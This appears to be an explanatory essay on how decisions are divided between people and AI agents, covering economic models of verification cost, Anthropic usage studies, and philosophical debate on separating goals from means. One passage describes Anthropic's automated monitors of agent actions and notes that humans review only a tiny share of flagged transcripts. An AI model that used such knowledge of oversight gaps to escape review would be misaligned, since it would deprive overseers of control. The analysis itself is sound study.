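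They stop being complements if people with the tool become so much less careful that *p* falls. Suppose a useful success is worth 100. Without the tool, every worker succeeds 90% of the time at an effort cost of 30. With it, every worker succeeds 80% of the time at an effort cost of 5. A worker who can use half of the successes goes from 45 − 30 = 15 to 40 − 5 = 35, a gain of 20. A worker who can use all of them goes from 90 − 30 = 60 to 80 − 5 = 75, a gain of 15. Both save the same effort, but the second worker loses more from the drop in successes because they can use all of them.

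Agrawal and colleagues found little evidence that separates these abilities from skill at carrying out the work. In one experiment they discuss, Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters' arguments became clearer, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity depends on skill at carrying out the work, while the other qualities depend on judgment. That is plausible, but rhetoric could just as well depend on skill at carrying out the work, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone spotted more opportunities.

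The model also predicts that AI will at first narrow the differences between workers, because it replaces skill at carrying out work, and later widen them, because people with better opportunity judgment gain more from a powerful tool. Most of the workplace studies that Agrawal and colleagues review find that less skilled workers gain most from AI, which fits the predicted narrowing, but the later widening is still a prediction.

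They also argue that better tools can make full automation less attractive. An automated system has to use judgment that somebody specified in advance, so they assume it spots only a fraction of the opportunities a person would. The effect can be large, because in this model the first miss ends the process. If a person's *g* is 0.9 and the automated system spots 90% as many opportunities, its *g* is 0.81, and the average number of improvements falls from 9 to about 4.3. The system then has to gain more than twice as much from each improvement to match the person. Better tools raise the person's *M*, which makes it even harder for the system to match them.

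This argument assumes that the person's tool improves while the automated system stays the same, although the same technical progress would probably improve both. It also assumes that the person has the higher *g*. An agent with a *g* of 0.95 would average 19 improvements to the person's 9, and the same arithmetic would then favour leaving the task to the agent. The formula explains why opportunity judgment is so valuable, but gives no reason to expect people to have more of it than agents.

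### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume the opposite in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) They expect agents to take over judgment along with everything else, and argue that the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check what agents have done.

Every task in their model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

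cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience

Companies automate a task when doing so costs less than a worker's wage. They can afford to verify it when the cost to verify is below a budget, which is the most they are willing to pay for a check. These two conditions divide all tasks into four zones, shown here with examples from the clinic:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
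|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: choosing a database index | Runaway risk zone: dividing the code into parts |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: taking blood from a nervous child | Pure tacit zone: settling a long quarrel between two of the doctors |

The runaway risk zone is where Catalini and colleagues differ most from verifier's law, Wei's claim that AI will master whatever is easy to verify. They expect companies to use agents even when nobody can soon tell how well the agents did, as with dividing up the code. On this view, a decision can pass from people to AI even if it is hard to check.

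A task can also enter this zone without any change in the AI. Suppose an expert has a wage of 60 and experience of 4, and the result takes two periods to appear. A check then costs 60 × 2 / 4 = 30, which is within a budget of 50. If the only experts available have half as much experience at the same wage, the check costs 60 and the company can't afford it. Hiring more experienced experts doesn't always help, because one with twice the experience who charges three times as much makes the check 50% more expensive.

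Catalini and colleagues think that experience will decline because people acquire it by doing the routine work that agents now take over. They call this the missing junior loop. In their simplest version, the long-run stock of experience is:

experience = (time on routine work + time on deliberate practice) / rate at which skills fade

If routine work falls by two-thirds and nobody practises in other ways, experience eventually falls by two-thirds, and checking then costs three times as much. Experts who check agents' work add to the problem because their corrections become training data for the next generation of agents.

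The best evidence Catalini and colleagues cite for the missing junior loop is a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the first step of their argument, that young people are getting less of this work. It doesn't show that experts in the 2040s will be worse at checking, and the paper expects that simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

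The formula also treats the whole wait for a result as a cost, on the grounds that whoever approves a piece of work stays answerable for it until the result is known. But people can often learn a lot before then. In Pan and colleagues' experiment with agents that inherited their own code, most of the later problems came from errors that existing tests could detect. A company that uses such early signs can verify more than the formula implies, although it will miss faults that appear only after years of use.

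### When it pays to skip the check

Companies that can't afford a check can either do without the agent or use it unchecked. A simple calculation shows when each company will choose to skip the check. The numbers are made up for illustration and don't come from Catalini and colleagues.

Suppose an agent does a task for the clinic, and a correct result is worth 100. The agent is right 90% of the time, and an undetected error costs 300. A perfect check finds every error, and the clinic then discards the faulty result and gains nothing.

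- Without a check, the clinic gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60.
- With a check that costs 25, it gets 0.9 × 100 − 25 = 65.
- With a check that costs 40, it gets 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50.

The check saves the expected cost of errors, which is 0.1 × 300 = 30, so it is worth buying at any price below 30. Now suppose that other people bear half the cost of an error. If the agent loses an urgent request, for example, the patient suffers much of the harm. The clinic's own loss from an error is then 150:

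| | Clinic bears the whole cost | Clinic bears half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 75 |
| Check that costs 25 | 65 | 65 |
| Check that costs 40 | 50 | 50 |

The clinic now does best without a check and will pay at most 15 for one. The left-hand column still gives the right totals for the clinic and its patients together, so the cheaper check is still worth having. Any check that costs between 15 and 30 would benefit them jointly, but the clinic won't buy it. Catalini and colleagues worry about this case, in which a company profits from unchecked use and others bear the risk.

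However, skipping a check isn't always a mistake. When the check costs 40, unchecked use gives a better total even after counting all the harm to patients. The patients harmed by the errors may still have a fair complaint about who bears the loss and whether they agreed to it.

Catalini and colleagues recommend making companies liable for the harm their agents cause, or making them insure against it. If the clinic has to compensate its patients in full, it will again pay up to 30 for a check. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Catalini predicts a business of "liability as a service", in which companies will succeed if they understand the risks of agents' work and can cover the losses. That favours companies with a lot of money. A small firm that would go bankrupt before paying for a serious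 error doesn't bear the full cost, even if it is legally liable.

More reliable agents also weaken the case for checking. At 99% reliability, the expected cost of errors in the example falls from 30 to 3, so a human check is rarely worth doing. But if people respond by giving agents bigger decisions, where an error costs 3,000, the expected cost is 30 again. Human checking therefore becomes less valuable only if errors become rarer faster than the stakes rise. Catalini and colleagues mostly take the verification budget as given in their core model, so their four zones don't capture this.

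A cheap, imperfect check can be worth more than a perfect one. Suppose a second AI costs 2 per task and catches half of the errors. If the clinic bears the whole cost of the remaining errors, it gets 90 − 15 − 2 = 73, more than with either human check. But Catalini and colleagues warn that two AI systems with similar training may miss the same errors. If the second AI catches only one error in twenty, the clinic gets 90 − 28.5 − 2 = 59.5, slightly less than with no check, and it may feel safe enough to give the agent riskier work. The value of the check therefore depends heavily on how much the two systems' errors overlap, which Catalini and colleagues assume is large but don't measure.

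### Will agents take over judgment too?

The economists agree that carrying out work is becoming cheap, but they disagree about whether judgment will stay scarce. Agrawal and colleagues treat a machine's judgment as fixed in advance and a person's as flexible. Catalini and colleagues reply that agents "increasingly internalize the very judgment capacities these models reserve for humans". They expect that agents which keep learning and can simulate the consequences of different actions will find opportunities and choose the best response without a person's help.

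People would then run out of time to check AI work before the work became too hard for them to judge. Suppose the practice manager can tell in ten minutes whether an agent's work is good. She can easily supervise one agent that delivers something every hour. A hundred such agents would create 1,000 minutes of checking every hour, enough for about 17 managers. She could still judge any one piece of work as well as before, but she wouldn't have time to check most of them.

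Catalini and colleagues forecast that agents will acquire judgment, and their model assumes that they will. The evidence so far is mixed. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, for example, its best model usually improved on a researcher's choice when the researcher had gone wrong, but seldom when the choice had been strong.

Their conclusion that people will keep verification is also partly a matter of definition. When a check becomes measurable, as with a test that a program either passes or fails, they reclassify it as execution, which agents can do. Human verification is then whatever nobody has yet found a way to measure, so people will always do the verifying, even if there is less and less of it to do. All three models leave people with the work that the economists assumed AI couldn't do, so we can't use the models to test that assumption.

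The two sides disagree less about payoff judgment than they first appear to. Catalini and colleagues leave people the role of resolving conflicts between values that no formal objective captures. Payoff judgment includes this role, but also much that agents could learn from data. For example, to decide whether phone calls suit patients with a returning complaint, the clinic needs to know how many of them end up needing a visit anyway, which it can learn from its records. It also has to decide how much a longer wait for one group matters compared with a wasted journey for another. Better predictions don't determine these weights, just as they don't determine the weights in the double-booking formula. An agent might infer them from what patients and staff say they want, but who is entitled to set them depends on how the organisation is run.

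The models differ more clearly on opportunity judgment, so they could be tested against each other there. If Agrawal and colleagues are right, better tools should raise the pay of people who are good at finding things to improve, and full automation should remain rare wherever new opportunities keep appearing. If Catalini and colleagues are right, agents should eventually find those opportunities as well as people do. Pay should then shift towards people who can check agents' work and take responsibility for it, and unchecked use of agents should spread fastest where someone other than the user bears the losses.

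### An early forecast and how it has fared

The economist Daron Acemoglu used a similar distinction to forecast AI's effect on the whole economy. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first released in 2024) separates easy-to-learn tasks from hard-to-learn ones. In a hard-to-learn task, the right decision depends on many details of the context, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Choosing a database index would be easy to learn, while deciding whether to take online bookings would be hard.

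Acemoglu bases his estimate on Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain to the whole economy from a small change is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He counted only tasks that companies could profitably give to AI, about 4.6% of the total. He estimated that total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, would rise by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Early studies of AI at work had mostly covered easy tasks, so he expected smaller savings on hard ones and lowered the forecast to less than 0.53%.

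Ten years have not passed, so nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right. It would be difficult to confirm in any case, because 0.66% over a decade is less than 0.07% a year, and productivity varies by much more than that for other reasons. But some of its inputs already look dated. Acemoglu used an average saving of 27%, which came from early studies of call-centre workers and writing tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with newer experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers, and projects how much further AI will improve:

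19.9% of tasks × 175.1% productivity gain × 57% labour share of costs ≈ 20%

This rival forecast is about thirty times Acemoglu's figure. It counts every task that AI could affect, whether or not using AI there would be profitable. It also uses a productivity gain where Hulten's theorem requires a cost saving. The two are nearly equal only when they are small. If workers produce 2.75 times as much per hour, a gain of 175%, the labour cost of each unit falls by about 64%. With that figure, the same multiplication gives about 7% over ten years, which is still more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

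Acemoglu's distinction has held up better than his numbers. It is close to the one Wei and Karpathy draw between tasks with and without a good check, although AI has since improved at some open-ended work too. Economists still use Acemoglu's forecast as the standard case for modest gains. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites it this way, alongside newer growth models by Jones and Tonetti in which a few slowly improving tasks, which Jones calls weak links, hold back everything else.

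Weak links matter when a product needs every step and one step can't replace another. Suppose each new version of the booking system takes eight weeks of coding and testing, plus two weeks for people to decide what to build and check that the result matches. If agents cut the eight weeks to almost nothing, the clinic can have new versions five times as often. Even a perfect coding agent can't make them more frequent than that while people still need the two weeks. Those two weeks are then the most valuable part of the process and the part the clinic has most reason to automate next.

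## Who makes which decisions when people work with AI today?

Usage records show which decisions people keep today, while the economic models start from assumptions about which ones they will keep. The most detailed records come from Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A typical session has about four rounds. In each one, the person writes a prompt and Claude then takes about ten actions, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. Anthropic had a language model read the transcript of each session, list every meaningful decision, label it as planning or execution, and attribute it to the person or to Claude. These labels give the person's share of the planning decisions and their share of the execution decisions in each session.

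Suppose the manager of the clinic asks an agent to add reminder texts to the booking system. She says that texts should go out two days ahead, that patients can cancel by replying, and that the job is done when a test message reaches her phone. The agent decides not to send texts at night. The manager has then made three of the four planning decisions (75%). She also asks for the code to be in Python, because the clinic's part-time programmer knows it, and the agent makes four other choices about files, code and commands. She has therefore made one of the five execution decisions (20%).

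That is close to the real average. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Claude took about eight actions per prompt when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. People who leave the planning to Claude may let it run for longer. But longer runs could also be the cause, because they give Claude more occasions to decide something before anyone can step in.

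### What the 70% figure measures

Claude was already making about 30% of the planning decisions in Anthropic's data, so Anthropic's summary that people decide what to build and the agent decides how is a simplification. Some of these decisions were probably about technique, because the classifier counts "which approach to take" as planning. Others would have been like the decision about texts at night, which patients notice and nobody asked the agent to make.

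The percentages also give every decision the same weight. Whether to take online bookings at all and which date format to use in the reminder would each count as one planning decision. A person could therefore make 70% of the planning decisions and still leave the important ones to the AI.

Part of the human share arises because someone has to open an interactive session and ask for something, and that request is itself a planning decision. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and no person is there to reply, though it says such use is a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer decisions there, so the 70% is probably too high for coding agents as a whole.

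Anthropic was also using its own models to study its own product. It checked some of the classifications against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. But no automatic record shows who made a decision. If the manager replies "yes, do that" to a plan that Claude proposed, the classifier has to credit one of them with the decision, and even a human reader would find it hard to say whether approving a plan counts as deciding.

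The study's main limitation is that it measures what people hand over to AI, which may be less than what AI could do well. The manager may choose the timing of the texts because the agent would choose badly, because she cares about it, or because she didn't think to ask. The classifier also separates decisions about what to do from decisions about how to do it, but doesn't record whether anyone could check them. The results therefore can't show whether the 20% of execution decisions that people kept were the ones without a good test, such as how to divide the code into parts. Labeling each decision by whether it can be checked would help to find out.

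### What expertise adds

If people still supply most of the planning, their understanding of the problem should affect the results. Anthropic's classifier rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. The rating reflects knowledge of the subject rather than coding skill, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce.

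A session counted as a verified success if the classifier judged that the person got what they wanted and the transcript held at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or the person's explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and with users from the same broad occupational group:

| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
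|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written, after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the subject seems to be enough. Having a software-related job matters less. People in those jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else.

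Experts also got more work out of each prompt. Their prompts led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices, a difference of 140%. Much of that gap reflects differences in what they were doing. After controlling for the type and value of the task, occupation, month and model family, each step up the expertise scale comes with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from novice to expert.

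These results fit the idea that people who understand a problem make better planning decisions and notice sooner when the agent goes wrong. But the expertise rating and the judgment of success both come from the same transcript. If Claude keeps correcting a user in a session that goes badly, the user will look like a novice partly because the session went badly. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic acknowledges that this may just be because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

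Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of experts shrinks over time. If it does, models are probably starting to supply the judgment that users now bring.

### Consequential work in ordinary chats

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people give AI the trivial work outside coding and keep anything important for themselves. They used 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer chat service in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis for the Stanford University team and had the right to review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

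A model rated each task by whether its effects could be undone, who would see the result, and how much harm an error could do. Of the conversations with a task to rate, 44% were consequential, meaning the work affected outsiders, was hard to undo, or could do serious harm inside an organisation if it went wrong. Another 12% involved high-stakes work, such as contracts and regulatory filings. Together, the two groups make up about 37% of all Claude conversations, not over half as Anthropic describes, because about a third of conversations had no task to rate.

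Bringing important work to AI doesn't mean letting it decide. Shao and colleagues also rated how far the person or the AI drove each conversation. In 72% the person led and Claude assisted, and in 18% Claude worked alone or with minimal human input. That 18% is an average over very different tasks:

| Task | Conversations in which Claude worked mostly alone |
|---|---|
| Making presentations | 58.7% |
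| Converting documents to another format | 53.3% |
| Making spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

This contrast comes partly from what a chatbot can do. It can produce a whole spreadsheet, but it can't take a pill or unscrew the back of a printer, so a person who needs help with those tasks has to stay involved.

Some "human-led" conversations were only loosely supervised. Most people gave Claude vague, high-level goals, and 41% of requests got the lowest score for being broken into steps because they asked for everything at once. People did take more care as the stakes rose. Conversations grew from 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of people who used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. The pattern partly reverses at the highest stakes. People significantly reworked Claude's output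 in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, where more of them asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. But people may be asking for explanations because they need them before they can make good changes, as when someone who doesn't know contract law asks what a clause means.

The categories may be inaccurate. For each question, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten public conversations. Agreement was 56% at first, and they reworded the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten, which is little evidence that the wording works on other conversations. Anthropic reports that some questions in its programme for outside researchers worked well on the public conversations but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, where nobody could read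 the underlying chats to find the errors. The sample also excluded Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it is weak evidence about decisions inside large companies.

### Where people leave the most choices to AI

In the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, a classifier rated how much Claude could decide on its own, from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and short factual answers scored lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if people gave AI the checkable decisions and kept the rest, since Claude would then have the most freedom on tasks with a clear right answer.

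In translation, the original text settles most decisions. Someone who asks for a website without mentioning colours, layout or what goes on the front page leaves dozens of choices to the model, many of them matters of taste. No agreed test exists for these choices, but the user's preference is the only one that counts, and the user can look at the page in a minute and ask for changes.

Claude's autonomy also varies by product. It was higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) for 26 of 31 kinds of output, by an average of 0.37 points. About two-thirds of the difference came from people handing over more of the same task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Better models don't fully explain the difference, because a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that all used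 Claude Sonnet. The same decision can pass from a person to AI without the AI getting any better at it, though people who already want to delegate may pick the tool that makes delegating easy. The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's index found coding tasks moving from chat to the channel that includes Claude Code.

### Which decisions people want to keep

Usage data can't show whether people are happy with how decisions are divided. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) asked 20 university students to complete five everyday tasks with an AI agent called OpenClaw. The students gave it wide freedom to find files and plan a schedule, but wanted to confirm before it emailed a professor. They handed over the planning but kept control of one step of execution, based on the stakes and whether they could undo the action. Twenty students who knew AI well are too few to show how common this is, but the result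 is a reason not to assume that people always keep planning for themselves.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants gave separate answers about how much work an agent should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the agent should lead, and who should have the final say on consequential decisions. Their answers depended partly on trust and money, and partly on whether they valued doing the activity themselves. A single percentage for "delegation" therefore combines preferences that people hold separately.

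In spring 2026, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users which of their tasks AI would never be able to do, and why. They most often answered that AI lacks judgment, awareness of context and a sense of the situation. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could already do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did.

Experienced workers may know of difficulties that beginners haven't met yet. They may also have less practice at delegating, and respondents who gave Claude whole tasks rated its abilities higher. That could be because they had seen it succeed, or because people who expect success delegate more. The survey covers what Claude users believe, and about 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

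### AI-led research at Anthropic

The fastest reported change is at Anthropic, which estimated that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September.

According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic rated its internal AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "led" a task if it reached the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none of it was fully autonomous.

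A person still decides what the task is. *When AI builds itself*, an earlier Anthropic report, describes how the work of Anthropic's employees changes as they gain experience. Beginners do assigned tasks, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they are given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. AI-led work seems to match the middle stage. A person would choose the goal and Claude would choose the approach, which the coding study counts as planning. This is compatible with the average of 70% human planning among Claude Code users.

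The estimate depends heavily on Claude's judgment. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If Claude overstated AI's part in the work, the total would be too high, and outsiders can't inspect the records to check.

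Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic too. IT之家 reports that one system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks transcripts afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week, of which people look at about 50. Both systems search for dangerous actions rather than poor research choices, but their figures show that people see very few of an agent's decisions.

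Some outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The findings make it more believable that Claude does a large share of the work, but a faster pace doesn't show who chose the direction.

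Some observers expect AI to take over the rest of the work quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes the remaining three-quarters of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter. If Anthropic's staff began with the tasks whose results were easiest to check, progress on the rest should be slower.

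## Can a goal be separated from the means of reaching it?

A manager who chooses the goal and leaves the approach to an agent assumes that choosing the approach will raise no further questions about what she wants. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about this assumption, usually when writing about doctors, officials and scientists.

### The case for separation

Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor takes healing as given and looks for the easiest and best way to do it. The doctor works backwards from that goal to a step that is possible now, much as a geometer analyzes a problem. A coding agent plans in much the same way. To send a reminder, it needs a phone number, so it first adds a place to store one.

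Aristotle allows that people can reason about their goals. He describes practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what contributes to a good life in general. A doctor at work takes the goal of healing as given, but she can still ask how much of her life to give to medicine.

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, built a similar distinction into a theory of organisations. In *Administrative Behavior* (first published in 1947), Simon (1997) traces decisions to factual premises, about what is or will be the case, and value premises, about what somebody wants. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes Simon's definition of facts as claims about what is, "however conjectural". A factual premise may therefore be a guess that nobody can check, such as how easy the clinic's code will be to change in five years.

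Simon also has a political reason for separating goals from means. If a fire chief could decide that parks mattered more than fire trucks and turn the fire department into a recreation department, nobody could hold him responsible for putting out fires. A higher authority therefore sets his main goal and leaves him to decide how to reach it.

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes organising a whole government this way. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which could include health, leisure and inequality as well as income, and betting markets would estimate how each proposed policy would affect it. If traders expected the measure to reach 103 with a policy and 101 without it, the policy would become law. The first figure would come from bets that pay according to later welfare and are refunded if the government doesn't adopt the policy. Hanson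 told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy already combines a way of adding up values with a way of adding up information, and that he wants to replace only the second. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". The economist Tyler Cowen replied that he would bet against futarchy, because he doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily.

The logic behind all this is simple. Suppose the clinic could give every possible outcome *o* a score *u*(*o*) for how good it is. If action *a* leads to outcome *o* with probability *P*(*o* | *a*), the best action is the one with the highest expected score:

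expected score of *a* = sum over all outcomes of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The clinic supplies *u*. Everything else in the formula is a question of fact, so the clinic can delegate it to an expert, a market or an AI without giving up any choice about what it wants.

Ranking the outcomes isn't enough to choose an action, because most actions have uncertain results. Suppose the clinic prefers a day when everyone is on time to a day with a few short waits, and prefers either to a day when the whole schedule collapses. One schedule always produces a few short waits. Another keeps everyone on time nine days in ten and collapses on the tenth. If the three outcomes score 100, 80 and 0, the second schedule is better, averaging 90 against 80. If they score 100, 95 and 0, which keeps them in the same order, the first is better, averaging 95 against 90.

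Given the scores, the conclusion follows. The objections are about whether anybody can supply them before the work begins.

### A ranking that nobody can finish

The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that officials could ever list and weigh everything they care about. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he imagines an administrator who has to set policy on inflation. To follow the ideal method, the administrator would first list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. The administrator would then work out how much of each is worth a given amount of every other, which Lindblom says would require a "prodigious" inquiry.

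Comparing every pair of possible outcomes quickly becomes impractical. If an outcome for the clinic has ten features, each present or absent, there are 1,024 possible outcomes and 523,776 pairs. The clinic could score each feature separately and add the scores, which takes only ten numbers. But adding the scores means assuming that a short phone queue is worth the same whether or not patients can also book online, and that assumption is itself a claim about what the clinic wants.

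This objection proves less than it seems to, because a clinic only has to rank the options it has. In the earlier example of two schedules, the second saved patients 40 minutes of waiting but left the doctor idle for 20 minutes more. The two schedules are equally good if one minute of the doctor's time is worth two minutes of a patient's. To choose between them, the manager only needs to know whether she values the doctor's time at more or less than that, and an agent can calculate this threshold for her.

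The design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber make a harder version of the objection in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrast "tame" problems, such as a chess puzzle, with "wicked" ones, such as poverty. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, no end point and no final test of a solution, and every serious attempt to solve it changes the situation. People who describe poverty as a lack of income will look for different solutions from people who describe it as a lack of skills. With such problems, the planner has neither a settled list of outcomes nor scores for them.

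Suppose the manager tells an agent that the phone queue is too long. The cause may be too few receptionists, too few appointments, or patients who ring for test results that the clinic could send them. Each cause requires a different program. Why people ring is a factual question, and an agent with access to the call records could probably answer it. But the agent would also need to know whether the clinic wants fewer calls or better help for callers, and the manager may never have distinguished the two.

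People can make decisions before they have finished ranking their aims. Simon gives the example of a recreation department that wants to improve children's health, occupy their leisure time and prevent delinquency. Its administrator may never compare these aims, but a programme that emphasises athletics for adolescent boys still weights them in a particular way. An AI agent also weights aims when it fills a gap in its instructions, whether or not anyone notices.

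### Means that matter in themselves

The philosopher John Dewey also argued against separating goals from means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he argues that people can't sensibly value a goal without considering what it takes to reach it. He uses Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down a house whenever they want pork. The villagers are right about how good the pork is, but wrong to value it without considering the houses they destroy to get it.

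The clinic could cut missed appointments by sending reminders, charging a deposit, or refusing further bookings to anyone who has missed two. If the manager asks only for a quarter fewer missed appointments, all three may satisfy her request, but she would probably object to the last one even if it worked. The practitioners who might refuse to use patients' race in scheduling, even to make waiting times fairer, would also be objecting to the means rather than the goal.

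A defender of separation can answer by describing outcomes more fully. "A quarter fewer missed appointments, with 40 patients refused care" is a different outcome from "a quarter fewer missed appointments, with everyone still welcome", and the clinic can score them differently. Simon answers in roughly this way. As Simonsen recounts, he concedes that a chain of means and ends fails to separate facts from values. He prefers to list the alternatives, work out all the consequences of each, and compare them, which here would mean counting turning patients away as a consequence.

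This keeps the formula valid but makes delegation harder. The methods are now part of what the manager scores, so she can't finish scoring outcomes until she knows which methods are available. She can still leave the agent to find the methods and predict their effects, but she can't give it a one-line goal and be sure that every way of reaching it is acceptable to her.

### Goals that change along the way

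Programmers have their own version of this dispute. Around 1980, many thought a team should finish the specification, which states what a program must do, before starting the implementation. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, give two reasons why this can't work.

Sometimes the available technology forces a change to the specification. A stack is a list from which a program removes the newest item first. If programmers store it in an array, a block of memory with a fixed size, the stack may have a maximum depth that wasn't in the specification. An implementation can also add features that nobody asked for. If a programmer builds a text editor's search command from an existing pattern-matching routine that handles wild cards (symbols that stand for any text), the editor will also support them.

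*Specification and Transformation* (Feather, 1984) reports similar experience from the same research group, which was trying to turn specifications into programs with as much help from computers as possible. It lists several reasons why the process could not be fully automatic. Most are technical, such as a shortage of known techniques, and better AI removes many of them. But one reason applies however good the programmer is, because discoveries during implementation may suggest changes to the specification.

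Using an outside calendar service could limit the clinic's options or add to them. The service may allow only 15-minute appointments, so long consultations would take two slots. Or it may let a parent book three children together, which the manager hadn't thought of and immediately wants.

These examples don't quite refute Simon or Hanson. The manager may have preferred family bookings all along, in the sense that she would have said so if asked, and the agent's discovery may have changed only the list of options. Aristotle already allows for bad news of this kind, since in his account people who need money give up the search when they find they can't get it. If all learning were like this, the agent could report what is possible and let the manager apply her old values to the new list.

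Lindblom makes the stronger claim that people often don't know how they would trade one value against another until they face a choice between particular policies. His comparison of two methods of making policy, reproduced in *Muddling Through*, describes an ideal method in which administrators clarify objectives before they analyse policies. In the method he thinks they really use, choosing goals and analysing actions are "closely intertwined". The manager may sincerely say that efficiency matters most and then dislike every efficient schedule she sees, because she had no settled ranking of values to report.

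Lindblom's criticism has held up better than the method he proposed. *Incrementalism* (2015) finds that the evidence that people's powers of thought are limited, and that conflicting preferences affect policy, has grown stronger since 1959. But few people now follow his whole method. They use parts of it, often together with the optimisation he had presented as its rival. That combination suits work with an agent, which can optimise between conversations with the manager.

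### Dividing a decision into premises

Simon recognized that problems don't come to an administrator with facts and values "neatly sorted". A police department pursues criminals partly because it wants offenders punished and partly because it expects arrests to deter others, so a single objective can contain both a value and a prediction.

He replies that a mixed decision still has parts that people can examine separately. In his example, a city must decide the design, route and financing of a new street, and each question involves both values and facts. The values include safety, convenience and a fair division of the cost among taxpayers. The facts include how long each kind of pavement lasts and what each route costs. The decision depends on how much weight the city gives each objective and how far it predicts each plan will achieve them.

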